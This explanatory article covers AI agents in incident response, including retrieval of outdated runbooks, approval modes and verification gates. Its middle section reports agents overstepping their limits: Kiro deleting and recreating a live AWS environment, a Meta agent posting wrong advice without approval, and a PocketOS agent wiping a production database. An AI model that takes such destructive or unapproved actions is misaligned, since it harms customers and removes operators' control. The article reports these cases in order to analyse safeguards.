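# Acting on AI advice in site reliability and incident response: the risks and the checks that limit them

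## What does an AI system do when an online service breaks?

Site reliability engineering (SRE) keeps online services available, fast and correct. The discipline began at Google more than two decades ago, according to *AI in SRE*, a paper by Papapanagiotou, Malesevic and colleagues on how the company now uses AI for this work. Much of SRE is preventive, but services still fail. When a web shop stops taking payments, someone has to find out why and fix it, often within minutes. Companies increasingly give parts of that job to large language models, the kind of AI behind chatbots. A model reads measurements and documents from the failing service, suggests a cause and proposes a repair. Some systems also carry out the repair.

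An AI system often bases its advice on the company's own files, such as repair instructions and notes on earlier failures. These go out of date, and some describe a different fault with the same symptoms. An engineer or a program that follows the wrong one can make an outage worse.

### Incidents and on-call work

Engineers need a working definition of "broken". Google's *Service Level Objectives*, a chapter of its SRE handbook, starts with service-level indicators, which are measured quantities such as the share of requests that succeed or the time a reply takes. A service-level objective is a target for one of these quantities, such as 99.9% of requests succeeding. Google advises against a target of 100% because it would slow releases and require expensive, overly cautious engineering. Instead, it allows a small rate of failure, called the error budget. A service that must be available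 99.99% of the time can be down for around 13 minutes a quarter, according to Google's *Being On-Call*.

*From AIOps Pipelines to Agentic Service Operations*, a survey of AI in this field by Zhao, Qian and colleagues (2026), defines an incident as a period in which a service misses its objective or is credibly about to. It distinguishes the incident from its symptoms (what engineers can observe), its impact (what users or the business lose) and its root cause (the earliest condition in the chain that an operator could have acted on).

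The evidence comes from telemetry, which consists of the measurements, logs and traces that a running system produces. Measurements are numbers recorded over time, such as memory in use. Logs record single events, and a trace follows one request through every program that handles it. Traces matter because a large service consists of many small programs that call one another, and a fault in one shows up in its neighbours. Zhao and colleagues point out that queues and repeated requests can even make a neighbour look worse than the program where the fault began.

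A company that can afford only 13 minutes of downtime in three months cannot wait for office hours, so an on-call engineer carries a phone that rings when something fails. At Google, that engineer typically has 5 minutes to respond for services that customers use directly and 30 minutes for less urgent ones. Each incident takes six hours on average, including the analysis, the repair and the written account afterwards. Stress pushes people toward habit. If an alert fires for the fourth time in a week, and an outside system caused the first three, the engineer will be strongly tempted to blame that system again without checking. Teams also keep runbooks, which are written instructions for handling known kinds of fault, so that engineers don't have to work out those repairs from scratch.

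An incident passes through five stages. Detection is noticing the failure, usually through an automatic alert. In *Incident Management Guide*, Google's primer on the process, Crume, Cepoi and colleagues advise setting alerts on symptoms that customers feel, because a program's internal behaviour is a poor guide to whether users suffer. This is sensible, but it means that many different faults can set off the same alert. In triage, engineers group related alerts, judge how serious the incident is and pass it to the team that owns the failing part. In diagnosis, engineers look for where the cause lies and how it produced the symptoms. Mitigation is any action that restores service, whether or not it removes the root cause. In the last stage, learning, the team writes up what happened, fixes the underlying bugs and corrects the runbook.

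### An invented example: the standby region

This example is invented, but the mechanisms in it are real. An online shop releases a new version of its payment service. The new version has a memory leak: it never discards certain data, so its memory slowly fills. The program spends more and more of its time searching for memory to free, which slows down payments. Checkout slows down too, because it waits for payments. Programs that get no answer in time send their requests again, adding load to a payment service that already cannot keep up. The slow checkout then triggers an alert.

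Google's *Addressing Cascading Failures* explains how an overload can make itself worse. Slow requests stay in memory longer, and the resulting shortage of memory slows requests further. Retries add to the load. Suppose a server receives 100 requests a second more than it can accept, and rejects those 100. If the callers retry a second later, the excess grows to 200, then 300, and retries make up a growing share of the traffic.

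The root cause in the shop's case is the release. Rolling back to the previous version would remove the leak, while a restart would only clear the memory for a while. But the shop uses an AI agent, a language model that chooses its own steps and uses tools to pursue a goal. The agent retrieves a two-year-old runbook for this exact alert, with instructions to move all traffic to the standby region, a second site that the shop keeps for emergencies. Engineers wrote the runbook after a hardware failure in the main region, when the standby could carry the whole service. The company has since shrunk the standby to save money, and it can now handle only 4,000 of the service's 10,000 requests a second.

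The shop's standby can handle 4,000 requests, but if it receives all 10,000, it could serve far fewer than 4,000. In Google's illustration, a site that comfortably handles 1,000 requests a second receives 1,200 after another site fails. Its servers run out of resources and begin to crash, and the number of requests it answers drops well below 1,000. That site is overloaded by a fifth, whereas the shop's standby would receive two and a half times what it can handle. Crashed servers are also hard to bring back, because each one receives the full load as soon as it restarts. If only a tenth of the servers are healthy, engineers may have to cut traffic to about a tenth of normal before the service recovers. Servers that reject excess requests early and with little processing hold up better, but even they could serve no more than 4,000 of the shop's 10,000 requests.

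### From alert to recommendation

The agent starts work when it receives an alarm or a support ticket, with no engineer involved. Amazon Web Services (AWS), Amazon's cloud-computing business, sells an agent of this kind. According to AWS's *Autonomous incident response*, the agent compares each new alert within seconds with ongoing investigations, typically those from the previous 20 minutes. It checks which components the alerts concern, where those components are and when the alerts fired. It then links the new alert to an existing investigation or opens a new one, and an engineer can undo a wrong link. In the shop, the agent would probably put the alerts for slow payments and slow checkout in the same investigation.

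Next the agent queries telemetry. Google's system for this step, AI Alert, has about two minutes to do so, because any delay prolongs the outage. According to Papapanagiotou and colleagues, it searches many sources in parallel: monitoring data, logs, the record of recent changes to the service, and the map of which programs depend on which. It attaches its findings to the alert, with links to the underlying data so that the engineer can check them. For the shop, the most important findings would be a new payment release and memory use that has climbed ever since.

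The next step is retrieval, which means searching a store of documents and placing the best matches in the model's input before it answers. This is the usual way to supply information that the model's training cannot cover, such as last week's changes at one particular company. The engineers describe a second Google system, Incident Hypothesis, which draws on runbooks, logs and, "perhaps most importantly", patterns from similar past incidents. The shop's agent searches for the alert and finds the old runbook, whose wording matches closely. The text does not include the size of the standby region, so the runbook matches just as well after the region has shrunk.

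The model proposes a cause from this material. A careful system compares several explanations. AWS gives the example of a checkout service that slows down at peak hours, for which its agent considers three possible causes. Someone changed a configuration 20 minutes before the trouble began, but the change affected only how much detail the logs contain. An outside payment provider is slow, but it became slow after the checkout did. The pool of database connections is 94% full, it filled up just when the slowdown began, and no evidence contradicts this explanation, so the agent names it as the root cause. This is a vendor's example and doesn't measure how often the method succeeds, but it shows that the agent needs evidence that can rule out explanations.

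Last, the system proposes an action. AWS's agent writes a plan that lists the steps, the checks to make beforehand, the signs of success and a way to reverse the change. A good diagnosis does not guarantee a good plan. The shop's agent might correctly identify the new release as the cause and still recommend moving the traffic, because leaving a troubled region is a legitimate mitigation and the runbook for this alert prescribes it.

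Such help seems to save time even when the AI system cannot act. Papapanagiotou and colleagues report that showing engineers the suggested hypothesis cut the average time to mitigate by 10% in a controlled comparison at Google.

### Three ways of acting on the result

The steps so far require only read access (permission to look at a system), but carrying out the plan requires write access (permission to change it). Companies divide this step between people and software in three ways.

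In the most cautious arrangement, a human carries out the advice. AWS's agent originally worked this way: its plans could contain exact commands, but it could create only tickets and support cases itself. AWS reasoned that the most dangerous moment in an incident is when someone applies a fix under pressure, and wanted a person to make that decision. Most research systems also don't change anything themselves. Of the 22 that Zhao and colleagues audited, 14 only advise, six also run their own read-only investigations, and two can change the service. Wrong advice can still do harm when a person follows it, as in the Amazon outage of March 2026.

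In a second arrangement, the system carries out an action after a human approves it. AWS moved to this arrangement on 25 August 2026, according to its *What's new* (2026). Changes to resources are switched off by default, and every approval can be traced to the operator who gave it. In the current product, which AWS has renamed Ops Agent, the operator sees the exact operation, its target and the steps for reversing it, and "nothing runs until you approve". Microsoft offers a similar agent for its Azure cloud. In a sample message in Microsoft's *Run modes*, the agent reports that high memory use is slowing an application, proposes a restart, warns of 30 to 60 seconds of downtime and shows two buttons, Approve and Deny. The buttons appear only for operations on Azure infrastructure, so the agent can send an email or post a message without approval.

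Finally, the system can act alone. In Microsoft's Autonomous mode, the agent restarts the application and reports afterwards. Microsoft recommends human review for incidents in production, the live system that customers use, and suggests watching the agent's proposals for two to four weeks before letting it handle familiar cases without approval. A new agent starts in review mode, but each incident response plan defaults to Autonomous, so customers who want human review have to select it. Google's agent, AI Operator, needs a person's consent for critical operations but handles minor incidents alone. Google expresses this division in numbered autonomy levels. After acting, AI Operator waits for a set period, checks whether the alert has cleared, and investigates again if it has not.

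### Verification gates

Whichever arrangement a company chooses, it can add verification gates, which are checks that a proposed action must pass before it goes further or runs on the live system. *Large Language Models for Agentic NetOps and AIOps* (Bilal, Crowcroft and colleagues, 2026), a survey of language models in network and IT operations, requires that the agent have no way around its gates. An instruction to the model to be careful would not qualify. Google gets this effect by keeping its agents away from the low-level tools. To move traffic out of a site, an agent sends a request to a separate program, which applies the same safety rules to requests from agents and people.

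Gates and the measures around them fall into four families, and the shop could use any of them against the bad runbook.

- **Automatic checks** compare the plan with the present state of the system. One precondition for the move, a fact that must hold for the action to be safe, is that the standby has room for the traffic. With space for 4,000 requests a second and 10,000 on the way, the check fails and the move does not start.
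- **Human approval** puts the plan in front of an engineer. It helps here if the engineer remembers that the standby has shrunk, or takes the time to look.
- **Damage limits** restrict how much a wrong action can harm. The shop could move 5% of its traffic first and watch the result. The standby would cope easily with those 500 requests a second, though, and the shortage would appear only once the share passed 40%, so the shop would have to keep watching at every step.
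- **Undo** means returning the system to an earlier state. Engineers could send the traffic back to the main region, where the leaking payment release would still be running.

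## What has gone wrong when bad advice was acted on?

The example of the shop's outdated runbook was invented, but something similar happened at Amazon. In early March 2026, an engineer working on the company's online store followed inaccurate advice that an AI tool had inferred from an old internal wiki, and the mistake spread further than it should have. Amazon has confirmed this, but much of the rest of the story is disputed.

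Companies rarely publish full accounts of their failures. The Stack, a technology news site, counts about one complete public post-mortem a year from AWS. Outsiders therefore depend on leaked documents, unnamed employees and company rebuttals. They can learn from these cases how bad advice leads to damage, but not how often it does.

Several things usually have to go wrong before advice does harm. The document behind it may be outdated, or the model may draw a wrong conclusion from a sound document. A person may act on the advice without checking it. Permissions may allow an action that the task didn't require, and there may be no limit that keeps one mistake from affecting the whole system. A safeguard can address any of these five failures, so it matters which of them occurred.

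### Amazon's online store, March 2026

Amazon's store had four serious incidents within a week, according to Financial Times reporting summarised in Fortune's *Amazon puts humans further back in the loop* (Roytburg, 2026). In one, on 2 March, customers saw wrong delivery times at checkout. In another, a much larger outage on 5 March, shoppers could not check out, see prices or open their accounts for about six hours.

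The figures for Amazon's incidents on 2 and 5 March come from internal company documents that Business Insider cited and NDTV, an Indian broadcaster, relayed. The 2 March incident produced about 1.6 million errors and 120,000 lost orders, and Amazon's AI assistant, Q, was one of its triggers. The 5 March outage led to 6.3 million lost orders. According to the documents, the cause was a change that someone deployed to the live system without going through the formal documentation and approval process. *Proceed with caution* (Rogelberg, 2026) reports that Amazon blamed "a software code deployment" at the time.

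None of this connects the 5 March outage to AI advice, although some coverage conflates the two. The headline of Roytburg's article attributes the site's crashes to advice from an old wiki, and the only outage the article describes in any detail is the six-hour one. The outage with no reported link to AI advice lost more than 50 times as many orders as the one with a link.

Amazon published a correction of the Financial Times on 11 March, describing the incidents as separate and unrelated. It said that none had involved AI-written code and that only one, in which an engineer followed the advice from the wiki, had involved AI tools. Amazon called the cause of that incident "unrelated to AI" and blamed a user error that its own systems had allowed to have too broad an impact.

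Amazon's correction gives no date for that incident. If only one incident involved AI, and Q helped trigger the one on 2 March, then the advice from the wiki presumably led to the wrong delivery times. This is an inference from two separate accounts, and the correction does not confirm it. Amazon also did not say what the wiki covered, what the tool advised or what the engineer changed. The engineer may have been making a routine change rather than repairing a fault, so this may not have been incident response in the strict sense, but the stale document would have led to damage in the same way in either case.

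#### What the internal documents add

The leaked documents give AI a larger role than Amazon's correction does. The briefing note for a 10 March meeting of Amazon's retail technology teams to review the outages mentioned a "trend of incidents" with a "high blast radius" and "Gen-AI assisted changes", according to Ars Technica's *After outages, Amazon to make senior engineers sign off on AI-assisted changes* (2026), which carried the Financial Times report. Under contributing factors, the note listed new uses of generative AI for which safeguards were "not yet fully established". Roytburg adds that the Financial Times saw two versions of the document, and that the later one no longer mentioned AI-assisted changes.

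Outsiders cannot tell whether the deletion corrected a mistake or removed an embarrassing finding. The two accounts also contradict each other less than the headlines suggest. The note concerned a pattern going back to the third quarter of 2025, while Amazon's correction covers a few outages in a single week. "AI-assisted changes" is also a wider category than "AI-written code", since it includes commands that an engineer types on an AI tool's advice.

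The evidence for one incident is solid because Amazon admits that an engineer followed an AI tool's bad advice, which was based on an outdated source, and that the error spread. The claim that AI was a recurring factor in the preceding months is based on a line that Amazon's staff wrote and then removed.

OECD's *AI-Assisted Code Changes Cause Major Outages at Amazon* (2026), a machine-written entry in a public monitor of AI incidents, attributes the outages to inadequate review of AI-generated code and lists AWS services among those affected. Amazon denies both claims. The entry is dated 10 March, a day before Amazon's correction. Anyone who counts incidents from such a database would classify this one as a case of faulty code, although the only AI involvement that Amazon has confirmed was faulty advice.

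#### The 90-day reset

Amazon responded with a 90-day "code safety reset" for about 335 systems that directly affect shoppers, such as ordering and payments. Dave Treadwell, the senior vice president in charge of e-commerce services, told staff that the company would add "controlled friction" to changes in the most important parts of the store. According to NDTV's summary of the Business Insider report, engineers had to have two people review their work before changing code. They also had to record the change in an internal approval tool and pass automated checks based on Amazon's central reliability rules. Treadwell promised longer-term safeguards, including "deterministic" ones, which apply fixed rules and give the same answer every time, and others that use AI agents.

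The Financial Times reported an email in which Treadwell announced that senior engineers would have to sign off on AI-assisted changes by junior and mid-level colleagues. Amazon told several outlets that no such requirement exists, including the trade magazine Canadian Occupational Safety (*Amazon imposes 90 day ‘code safety reset’ after outages*). The denial is compatible with the reset, because the reset's new approval rule reportedly covers changes to critical systems whether or not AI was involved.

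The reset fits the 5 March outage well, because the change behind it had bypassed the approval process. It is less clear how well the reset fits the case of the wiki advice. Two reviewers could have objected if the engineer changed code, but a rule about code changes might not have applied if the engineer changed a setting or ran a command. Reviewers would also have needed a reason to doubt the advice, and they may have had access to the same outdated wiki.

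### AWS Cost Explorer, December 2025

In mid-December 2025, an AI agent interrupted Cost Explorer, a tool that shows customers of AWS, Amazon's cloud business, what they are spending. The interruption affected one region, in mainland China. The Financial Times reported in February 2026 that it lasted 13 hours, citing four people familiar with the matter. They said that engineers had let Kiro, Amazon's AI coding agent, make changes, and that Kiro had decided to "delete and recreate the environment".

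*2 Ways to Correct the Financial Times at AWS (So Far)* (Quinn, 2026) describes the action as a teardown and replacement through CloudFormation, an AWS tool that builds infrastructure from a written template. This is an ordinary repair for a test system, where nobody minds the downtime, but on a live service it cuts customers off until the rebuild is finished.

Amazon confirmed the interruption but rejected the explanation. It blamed a misconfigured role (a set of permissions) and argued that the same thing could happen with any developer tool or manual change. A spokesperson told The Stack that Kiro asks for authorisation by default before it acts, and that the engineer's role had "broader permissions than expected". Amazon did not deny that an AI tool took part. It called the tool's involvement a "coincidence", according to Landymore in *Amazon’s Blundering AI Caused Multiple AWS Outages*.

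The employees' version is largely compatible with Amazon's, since both describe permissions that were too wide. Landymore reports them saying that Amazon treated the AI tools as an extension of the operator and gave the tools the operator's permissions. The engineers did not need a second person's approval, as they normally would. One senior employee said that the engineers had let the agent resolve an issue "without intervention", and called the outages "small but entirely foreseeable". Amazon's account does not explain why the authorisation request failed to prevent the deletion. The engineer may have approved it, or may have configured Kiro not to ask.

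Employees also mentioned an earlier outage that involved a different AI assistant. Amazon called the claim that a second event had affected AWS "entirely false". *Amazon pushes back on Financial Times report blaming AI coding tools* reports that a spokesperson then clarified to GeekWire that the event had taken place elsewhere in Amazon. The denial was therefore only about which part of the company was affected.

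Amazon says the damage was slight, since the interruption affected only Cost Explorer in one of 39 regions and no customer asked about it. Quinn objects that AWS runs its Chinese regions as a separate partition, and that Cost Explorer was down for that whole partition. Even so, customers lose little when they can't view a spending chart for 13 hours. The same permissions would have been far more dangerous on a payment system.

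Amazon added several safeguards afterwards, including "mandatory peer review for production access". The Stack points out that the company did not say who counts as a peer, or whether the rule covers access for an agent. These details matter because a colleague who approves an engineer's access at the start of a shift will not see what an agent does with it hours later, but would see each planned deletion if it needed their approval.

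### Meta and PocketOS

An incident at Meta in March 2026 resembles the Amazon wiki case more closely. The Information reconstructed it from internal messages and an incident report. One employee posted a technical question on an internal forum, and an engineer asked an in-house AI agent to analyse it. The agent posted its answer on the forum without the engineer's approval. The answer was wrong, and an employee who acted on it exposed company and user data to staff who were not authorised to see it.

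The exposure lasted almost two hours, according to The Verge's *A rogue AI led to a serious security incident at Meta* (2026), and Meta gave the incident its second-highest severity rating. A spokesperson said that nobody had mishandled user data. Meta's defence was similar to Amazon's. It said that the agent had only answered a question, that a footer identified it as a bot, and that the engineer who acted could have avoided the incident with "other checks". The footer did not prevent the mistake, even though the employee's reply in the thread showed that they knew they were dealing with a bot.

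The agent at Meta did not change any technical systems. Nik Kairinos, who runs an AI safety company, said in ITPro's *Meta engineer trusted advice from an AI agent* that it "just needed a human to trust its output". Its one unapproved action was to publish a message, which showed advice from a private exchange with one engineer to people who had not asked the agent for anything. Companies tend to treat publishing a message as harmless, and Microsoft's approval buttons, for example, do not cover messages.

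A coding agent wiped the live database of PocketOS, a start-up that makes software for car rental firms, and the company's systems were down for more than 30 hours, according to IBTimes UK's *Startup Says AI Agent Went Rogue, Deleted Database, and Broke Live Systems*. The founder, Jeremy Crane, said that the agent had gone beyond its intended scope. The agent was not an incident-response tool, but the case is comparable to Cost Explorer because the agent could delete live data without having to persuade a human.

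### Which link failed?

The public evidence about each link is uneven, and for some links there is none.

| Case | Document | Inference | Person | Permissions | Limit on damage |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Amazon store, wiki advice | Outdated wiki | Inaccurate advice | Engineer followed it | Unknown | Error spread too far |
| Amazon store, 5 March | No reported role | No reported role | Someone skipped the approval process | Change could go live without approval | Outage lasted six hours |
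| Cost Explorer | No reported role | Agent chose to delete a live environment | Engineers reportedly let it work alone | Role too broad | Nothing blocked the deletion |
| Meta | Unknown | Inaccurate advice | Employee acted without enough checks | Agent could post without approval | Data stayed exposed for about two hours |
| PocketOS | Unknown | Agent exceeded its task | Unknown | Agent could delete live data | Nothing blocked the deletion |

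In the wiki case, it is hard to tell whether the fault lay in the wiki or in the tool's inference. Amazon said the tool "inferred" the advice, which suggests that the wiki did not state it explicitly. The tool may have accurately repeated an obsolete instruction, or it may have misapplied a page about something else. Updating the wiki would fix the first problem but not necessarily the second.

Amazon used the term "user error" for different mistakes in its two cases. In December, someone had given a role too many permissions before the agent acted. In March, an engineer chose to follow bad advice. Narrower permissions would probably have prevented the December interruption, but they might not have helped in March, since the engineer may have been authorized to make the change. "AI error" is just as vague. It could mean repeating a stale instruction, choosing a destructive repair or posting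 a message in the wrong place, and each calls for a different safeguard.

Amazon's own statement about the March incident shows the limits of the label. Amazon blames a user but concedes that its systems let the error have a broader impact than it should have, which means a safeguard was missing. Quinn, a longtime critic of AWS, emphasizes this point. On Quinn's reading, the AI tool gave bad advice based on outdated documents, and there were too few safeguards to keep one misinformed person from causing a wide failure. Quinn considers this a poor defence of the tool, but it fairly describes the facts Amazon admits, and it would apply equally if the engineer had found the outdated page without AI.

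Amazon also has a reasonable argument for tightening permissions. If a role allows a deletion, a tired engineer, a faulty script or an AI agent can carry it out, so tightening the role protects against all three. But this doesn't show that the AI made no difference to the chance of the accident. An engineer working by hand might have been much less likely to delete a live environment to fix it. An engineer who opens an old wiki page may also notice its date or an obsolete system name, which a model's summary can leave out. Amazon told the Financial Times that it had seen no evidence that mistakes were more common with AI tools, but showing that they are equally common would require comparing similar tasks done with and without AI.

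A single added safeguard could have prevented or limited the harm in both cases. If Kiro's role had not included permission to delete the Cost Explorer environment, the service would have stayed up even if the agent had made the same bad decision and the engineer had been just as inattentive. Requiring a second engineer to approve the plan instead would have worked only if that engineer recognised the danger. In the wiki case, the change could have gone to a small share of shoppers first. The advice would still have been wrong, but if the false delivery times had shown up in that group, far fewer than 120,000 orders would have been at risk (assuming that this was the 2 March incident).

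*How We Learned to Trust an AI Agent to Triage Production Incidents* (Somarouthu, 2026) describes an agent that the team behind Kiro's own service uses to investigate alarms. In one night-time incident, the agent produced a diagnosis and a recommended next step in 13 minutes and 35 seconds, and the on-call engineer decided what to do. Of the agent's tool calls, 96.9% only read data, and the team can put the rest behind gates. This arrangement guards well against another incident like Cost Explorer, because the agent mostly reads data and a human makes the decision. It offers less protection against another incident like the wiki case, because the agent's background material includes years of runbooks, alarm wikis and notes on past incidents, and the engineer who receives its brief at 2:46 in the morning has to judge whether any of that material is out of date.

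In all of these cases, people could trace the damage to one wrong step, or at most a few. In *Wild AI-related reliability incidents are coming*, reliability engineer Lorin Hochstein (2026) expects harder incidents. Hochstein is responding to a proposal by the software developer Boris Tane that agents should answer alerts first and call a human only when they are stuck. Hochstein thinks this will often work, but worries that when an incident is too complex for the agents, they will not recognise that they are stuck and will keep trying repairs that make things worse. By the time people step in, they would have to deal with both the original fault and the failed fixes, and the agents might still be adding more.

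In August 2026, Hochstein wrote that this incident was still to come. The prediction is based on other kinds of automation, where complex control systems have contributed to some of the worst failures, and on the observation that agents pursue goals in ways a human colleague would not. The Cost Explorer outage was a mild version of one part of it, if employees are right that the agent was meant to resolve an issue and caused the outage instead. In the full version, permissions and approvals would matter less once the trouble had begun. Engineers would first need a way to stop the agents, and then a reliable record of everything the agents had changed.

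## Why does retrieved guidance turn out to be outdated or about a different fault?

The engineer in Amazon's wiki case acted on advice that an AI tool had drawn from an outdated page. Amazon has not explained why the tool used that page. One possible reason is that retrieval systems normally rank documents by how closely they match the question, and an outdated page often matches as well as a current one.

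### How a search picks a runbook

Before any incident, software cuts each document into short passages. A model then converts every passage into a long list of numbers, called an embedding, in such a way that passages with similar wording or subject matter get similar lists. When an alert fires, the software converts its text into a list of the same kind and compares it with the stored ones. A common measure is cosine similarity. If q is the list for the alert and d the list for a passage, then

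similarity(q, d) = (q · d) / (|q| × |d|)

Here q · d means multiplying the two lists entry by entry and adding the products. Each list can also be treated as an arrow in space, and |q| and |d| are the lengths of those arrows. The result is 1 if the arrows point the same way and near 0 if the texts have little in common. The highest-scoring passages go into the model's input.

*Human-in-the-Loop Runbook Improvement with Agentic Support Automation* (D'Antonio and Xie, 2025) describes a system of this kind at AWS. The system supported eight on-call engineers who ran an online data reporting service. Each embedding had 1,536 numbers, each search returned five passages, and the agent had instructions to search the runbooks before using any other tool. The agent's first comment typically appeared 36 seconds after a ticket arrived.

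The similarity formula uses only the text of the alert and the text of the passage. The runbook's age, the standby region's current size and the release now running in production affect the result only if someone wrote them into those texts, and even then they are a few words among hundreds. *Self-Aware Vector Embeddings for Retrieval-Augmented Generation* (2026) gives the example of a policy whose time limit changes from 30 days to 60. A question about the limit is almost equally similar to both versions.

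Keyword search has the same weakness. In *HoH*, Ouyang, Pan and colleagues (2025) tested it on a collection that held current and earlier versions of the same Wikipedia articles. The top five results included a document with the current answer for 87% of questions and one with an outdated answer for 88%.

A search index can include old versions of documents by accident. *ContextNest* (2026), which proposes a way to govern the documents that agents read, contrasts an index of published documents with one built on raw storage. The raw storage also contains the version history, so a search can return a superseded runbook next to its replacement. The shop's engineers might have corrected their runbook months ago, but their agent could still find the old text.

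The Kiro team at Amazon has its agent read whole runbooks instead of fragments. According to Somarouthu, the agent gets a list of 107 runbooks, each for one situation, and opens the full text of the one that matches the ticket, including any warnings at the end. But it still chooses the runbook by its description, and a description that fits the ticket doesn't guarantee that the procedure still applies.

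### Four ways for a runbook to mislead

The advice in the shop's runbook was good until the company shrank the standby. It depended on the standby's capacity, which the writers had no reason to mention, so no sentence became false and proofreading would not reveal the problem. A reviewer would have to ask what must be true for each step to work.

Some obsolete instructions fail visibly. *SuperDRI*, by Zhu, Cahoon and colleagues, describes a Microsoft system that troubleshoots cloud databases with queries modelled on those from past incidents. In a test on 100 incidents, it ran 957 queries, and 36 failed because they named a table or other object that the database could not find. A failed query wastes a little time, but the shop's instruction to move the traffic would still run without an error message.

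Even if the shop had never shrunk its standby, the runbook would be a poor fit, because engineers wrote it for a hardware failure and today's cause is a memory leak in a new release. Moving traffic to the other region gets customers away from broken hardware, but if both regions run the same release, the standby servers' memory will start to fill up as soon as customers arrive. The move would delay the failure, which may be useful, but an engineer who believes the incident is over will soon get a second alert.

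In *A measurement substrate for agentic Kubernetes operations*, Odmark, Rubin and van der Vyver (2026) deliberately broke programs on a test system and had an agent repair them, with and without access to notes on past incidents. In one scenario, a program was slow because its limit on processor time was too low, but most of the closest notes were about a different fault, programs running out of memory. The search matched them because notes on both faults contain words such as "limit", "container" and "resource". As a result, the agent leaned towards raising the memory limit, which does nothing for a shortage of processor time.

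It is unclear how much harm this did. On a 100-point scale, the agent scored 6.8 points lower with all the notes available than without them, and 3.1 points lower in a later test with 40 runs on each side. An earlier test showed a gain of 9.1 points. None of these differences was statistically significant. So although the experiment is good evidence of how the wrong notes get retrieved, it is weak evidence of how often they spoil the repair.

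There may also be no suitable guidance to find. A search for the five best passages returns five even if none fits, unless the system sets a minimum score. At AWS, a faulty internal library caused an incident that no runbook covered. The agent retrieved a loosely related runbook on "dependency issues", which was little help, and the on-call engineer solved the problem by intuition.

A runbook can also have defects from the day it is published. Perhaps the engineer who first moved the shop's traffic paused some reporting jobs on the standby beforehand, and left this out of the runbook because everyone on the team knew about it. A colleague would remember to pause them, but a newcomer or a model would not know that a step was missing. Omissions seem to be the most common defect. *FixItFlow* (Unnikrishnan, Goel and colleagues, 2026) cites an internal Microsoft study of runbook complaints, which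 cover only the defects that somebody noticed. Missing information made up 32% of the complaints, broken links 13% and incorrect instructions 11%.

Finally, the model may add a step that the runbook does not contain. The shop's runbook ends once the traffic has moved. One of the five retrieved passages might come from another service's runbook, where the next step is to shut down the servers in the abandoned region. If the model merges the two runbooks, the shop loses the region it will want to return to. The AWS team caught a milder error of this type when its agent proposed a new runbook step to check a log file that did not exist in that context. D'Antonio and Xie trace the mistake to another service's runbook, and a human reviewer rejected the change. Better documents would not have prevented the mistake, since both runbooks may have been correct for their own services.

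These failures can occur together. The shop's standby has shrunk, and the incident has a different cause from the one the runbook was written for. If an engineer added the new capacity to the runbook, the agent might send only 4,000 requests a second to the standby but still leave the faulty release in place in both regions.

### How runbooks age and change

When engineers have incidents to handle, they usually put off updating runbooks. The AWS team's trial lasted 17 weeks and covered 232 tickets. In the first eight weeks, the agent only gave advice on new tickets. For the remaining nine, the team added a second agent to make runbook updates easier. Whenever engineers closed a ticket, the second agent compared the first agent's advice with what the engineers had done. It treated any difference as a gap in the runbooks and suggested an edit, which a person could accept or ignore.

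The suggestions did not remove the competing demands on the engineers' time. In two consecutive busy weeks with a total of 48 tickets, the engineers made two changes to the runbooks. They also made hardly any changes in some quiet weeks, and D'Antonio and Xie conclude that such a tool cannot replace a policy that requires or rewards updates. They report 28 changes over the whole trial in their text, but the weekly figures show 28 in the first eight weeks, before the second agent started, and another 21 in the next nine.

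During those 17 weeks the collection grew from 57 files to 80, and its word count rose by a third. The second agent looked for missing text but had no function for finding obsolete text. If a team adds to its runbooks at this pace and deletes little, the search can return more and more old passages. Several participants suggested that the agent regularly check the runbooks against the system's current behaviour, but the team had not built this.

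It is hard to tell whether the edits made incidents shorter. Engineers closed automatic alarm tickets after an average of 2.7 days in the first week and 0.7 days in the eighth, but the average rose to 8.8 days in one later week, and the trial had no comparison group.

D'Antonio, Xie and Guo (2026), in *Operational Runbooks as Living Documents*, measured how the language changed in the same runbooks over the same 17 weeks, so this is a second look at one team and not independent evidence. The rate of direct commands fell by 23%. Vague words such as "may" and "likely" became 10% more frequent, and words that express a constraint, such as "required" and "never", became 18% more frequent.

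Vaguer wording may be better or worse. "You may move the traffic if the standby has room for it" counts as vaguer than the direct command "Move the traffic to the standby", but it is much safer. "The standby may be able to take the traffic" is also vaguer, but it helps nobody. The researchers measured wording and deliberately drew no conclusions about quality.

Neither study shows how quickly runbooks go out of date. Zhu and colleagues write that manually written guides "quickly become outdated" but give no rate. Measuring one would require testing the steps in runbooks of known age against the current system.

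### What an outdated passage does to an answer

Ouyang and colleagues ran controlled tests of what happens once an outdated passage reaches the model, using 10,000 questions whose correct answers had changed between two editions of Wikipedia. They gave each model a passage with the current answer and some irrelevant passages, then added a passage with the old answer. The models also received the current date, the date of each passage and an instruction to prefer the most recent information. The table gives the results with two irrelevant passages. In the remaining cases, the model said it did not know.

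| Model | Correct, no outdated passage | Wrong, no outdated passage | Correct, one outdated passage | Wrong, one outdated passage |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama, 70 billion parameters | 93% | 4% | 81% | 15% |
| Llama, 8 billion parameters | 89% | 5% | 69% | 19% |
| Qwen, 7 billion parameters | 77% | 4% | 54% | 20% |

Adding a single outdated passage more than tripled every model's wrong answers, even though the text it was given also contained the right answer. Irrelevant passages did far less damage. Increasing them from two to six lowered the largest model's share of correct answers by less than half a point. An outdated passage offers a plausible answer to the question, which an irrelevant one does not. When the search found only the outdated passage, the models often gave a wrong answer with confidence. They were more likely to respond that they did not know when it found neither the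 outdated nor the current passage.

Rearranging the passages helped some models and hurt others. The largest model was right 90% of the time with the newest passage first and 75% with it last. The Qwen model was right 42% of the time with the newest passage first and 70% with it last. A company that tunes the order for one model would therefore need to retest it after switching to another.

The researchers also tested whether the models could identify which passage was current. When the largest model classified both passages correctly, it answered 93% of the questions correctly. When it classified the old passage as outdated but failed to classify the new one as current, 36% of its answers were wrong. Evidently, a model can still use a passage that it has correctly classified as outdated.

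These models date from 2024, and current ones are much stronger, but the problem still appears in a more recent test. In *Stale-Document Poisoning*, Ahmed, Galke Poech and Röttger (2026) collected 317 cases in medicine, law, software and platform policy in which official sources had reversed their position. They compared models' answers without any document to their answers after reading the outdated one. With the outdated document, 30% of a Llama model's answers and 37% of a Qwen model's changed from correct to incorrect. When the researchers also instructed the models to follow the document, the figures rose to 66% and 75%.

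That increase matters for incident response because companies want their agents to follow runbooks. Telling a model to stick to the written procedure keeps it from improvising, but probably also makes it more likely to carry out an obsolete step.

Ahmed and colleagues also found that the larger models switched to the right answer almost every time when the researchers stated explicitly when the old guidance had stopped applying. Adding dates to the documents made only a modest difference. In the shop's case, the note "Not valid since the standby was reduced in June" would make clear that the procedure no longer holds, which the model can't determine from "last edited two years ago."

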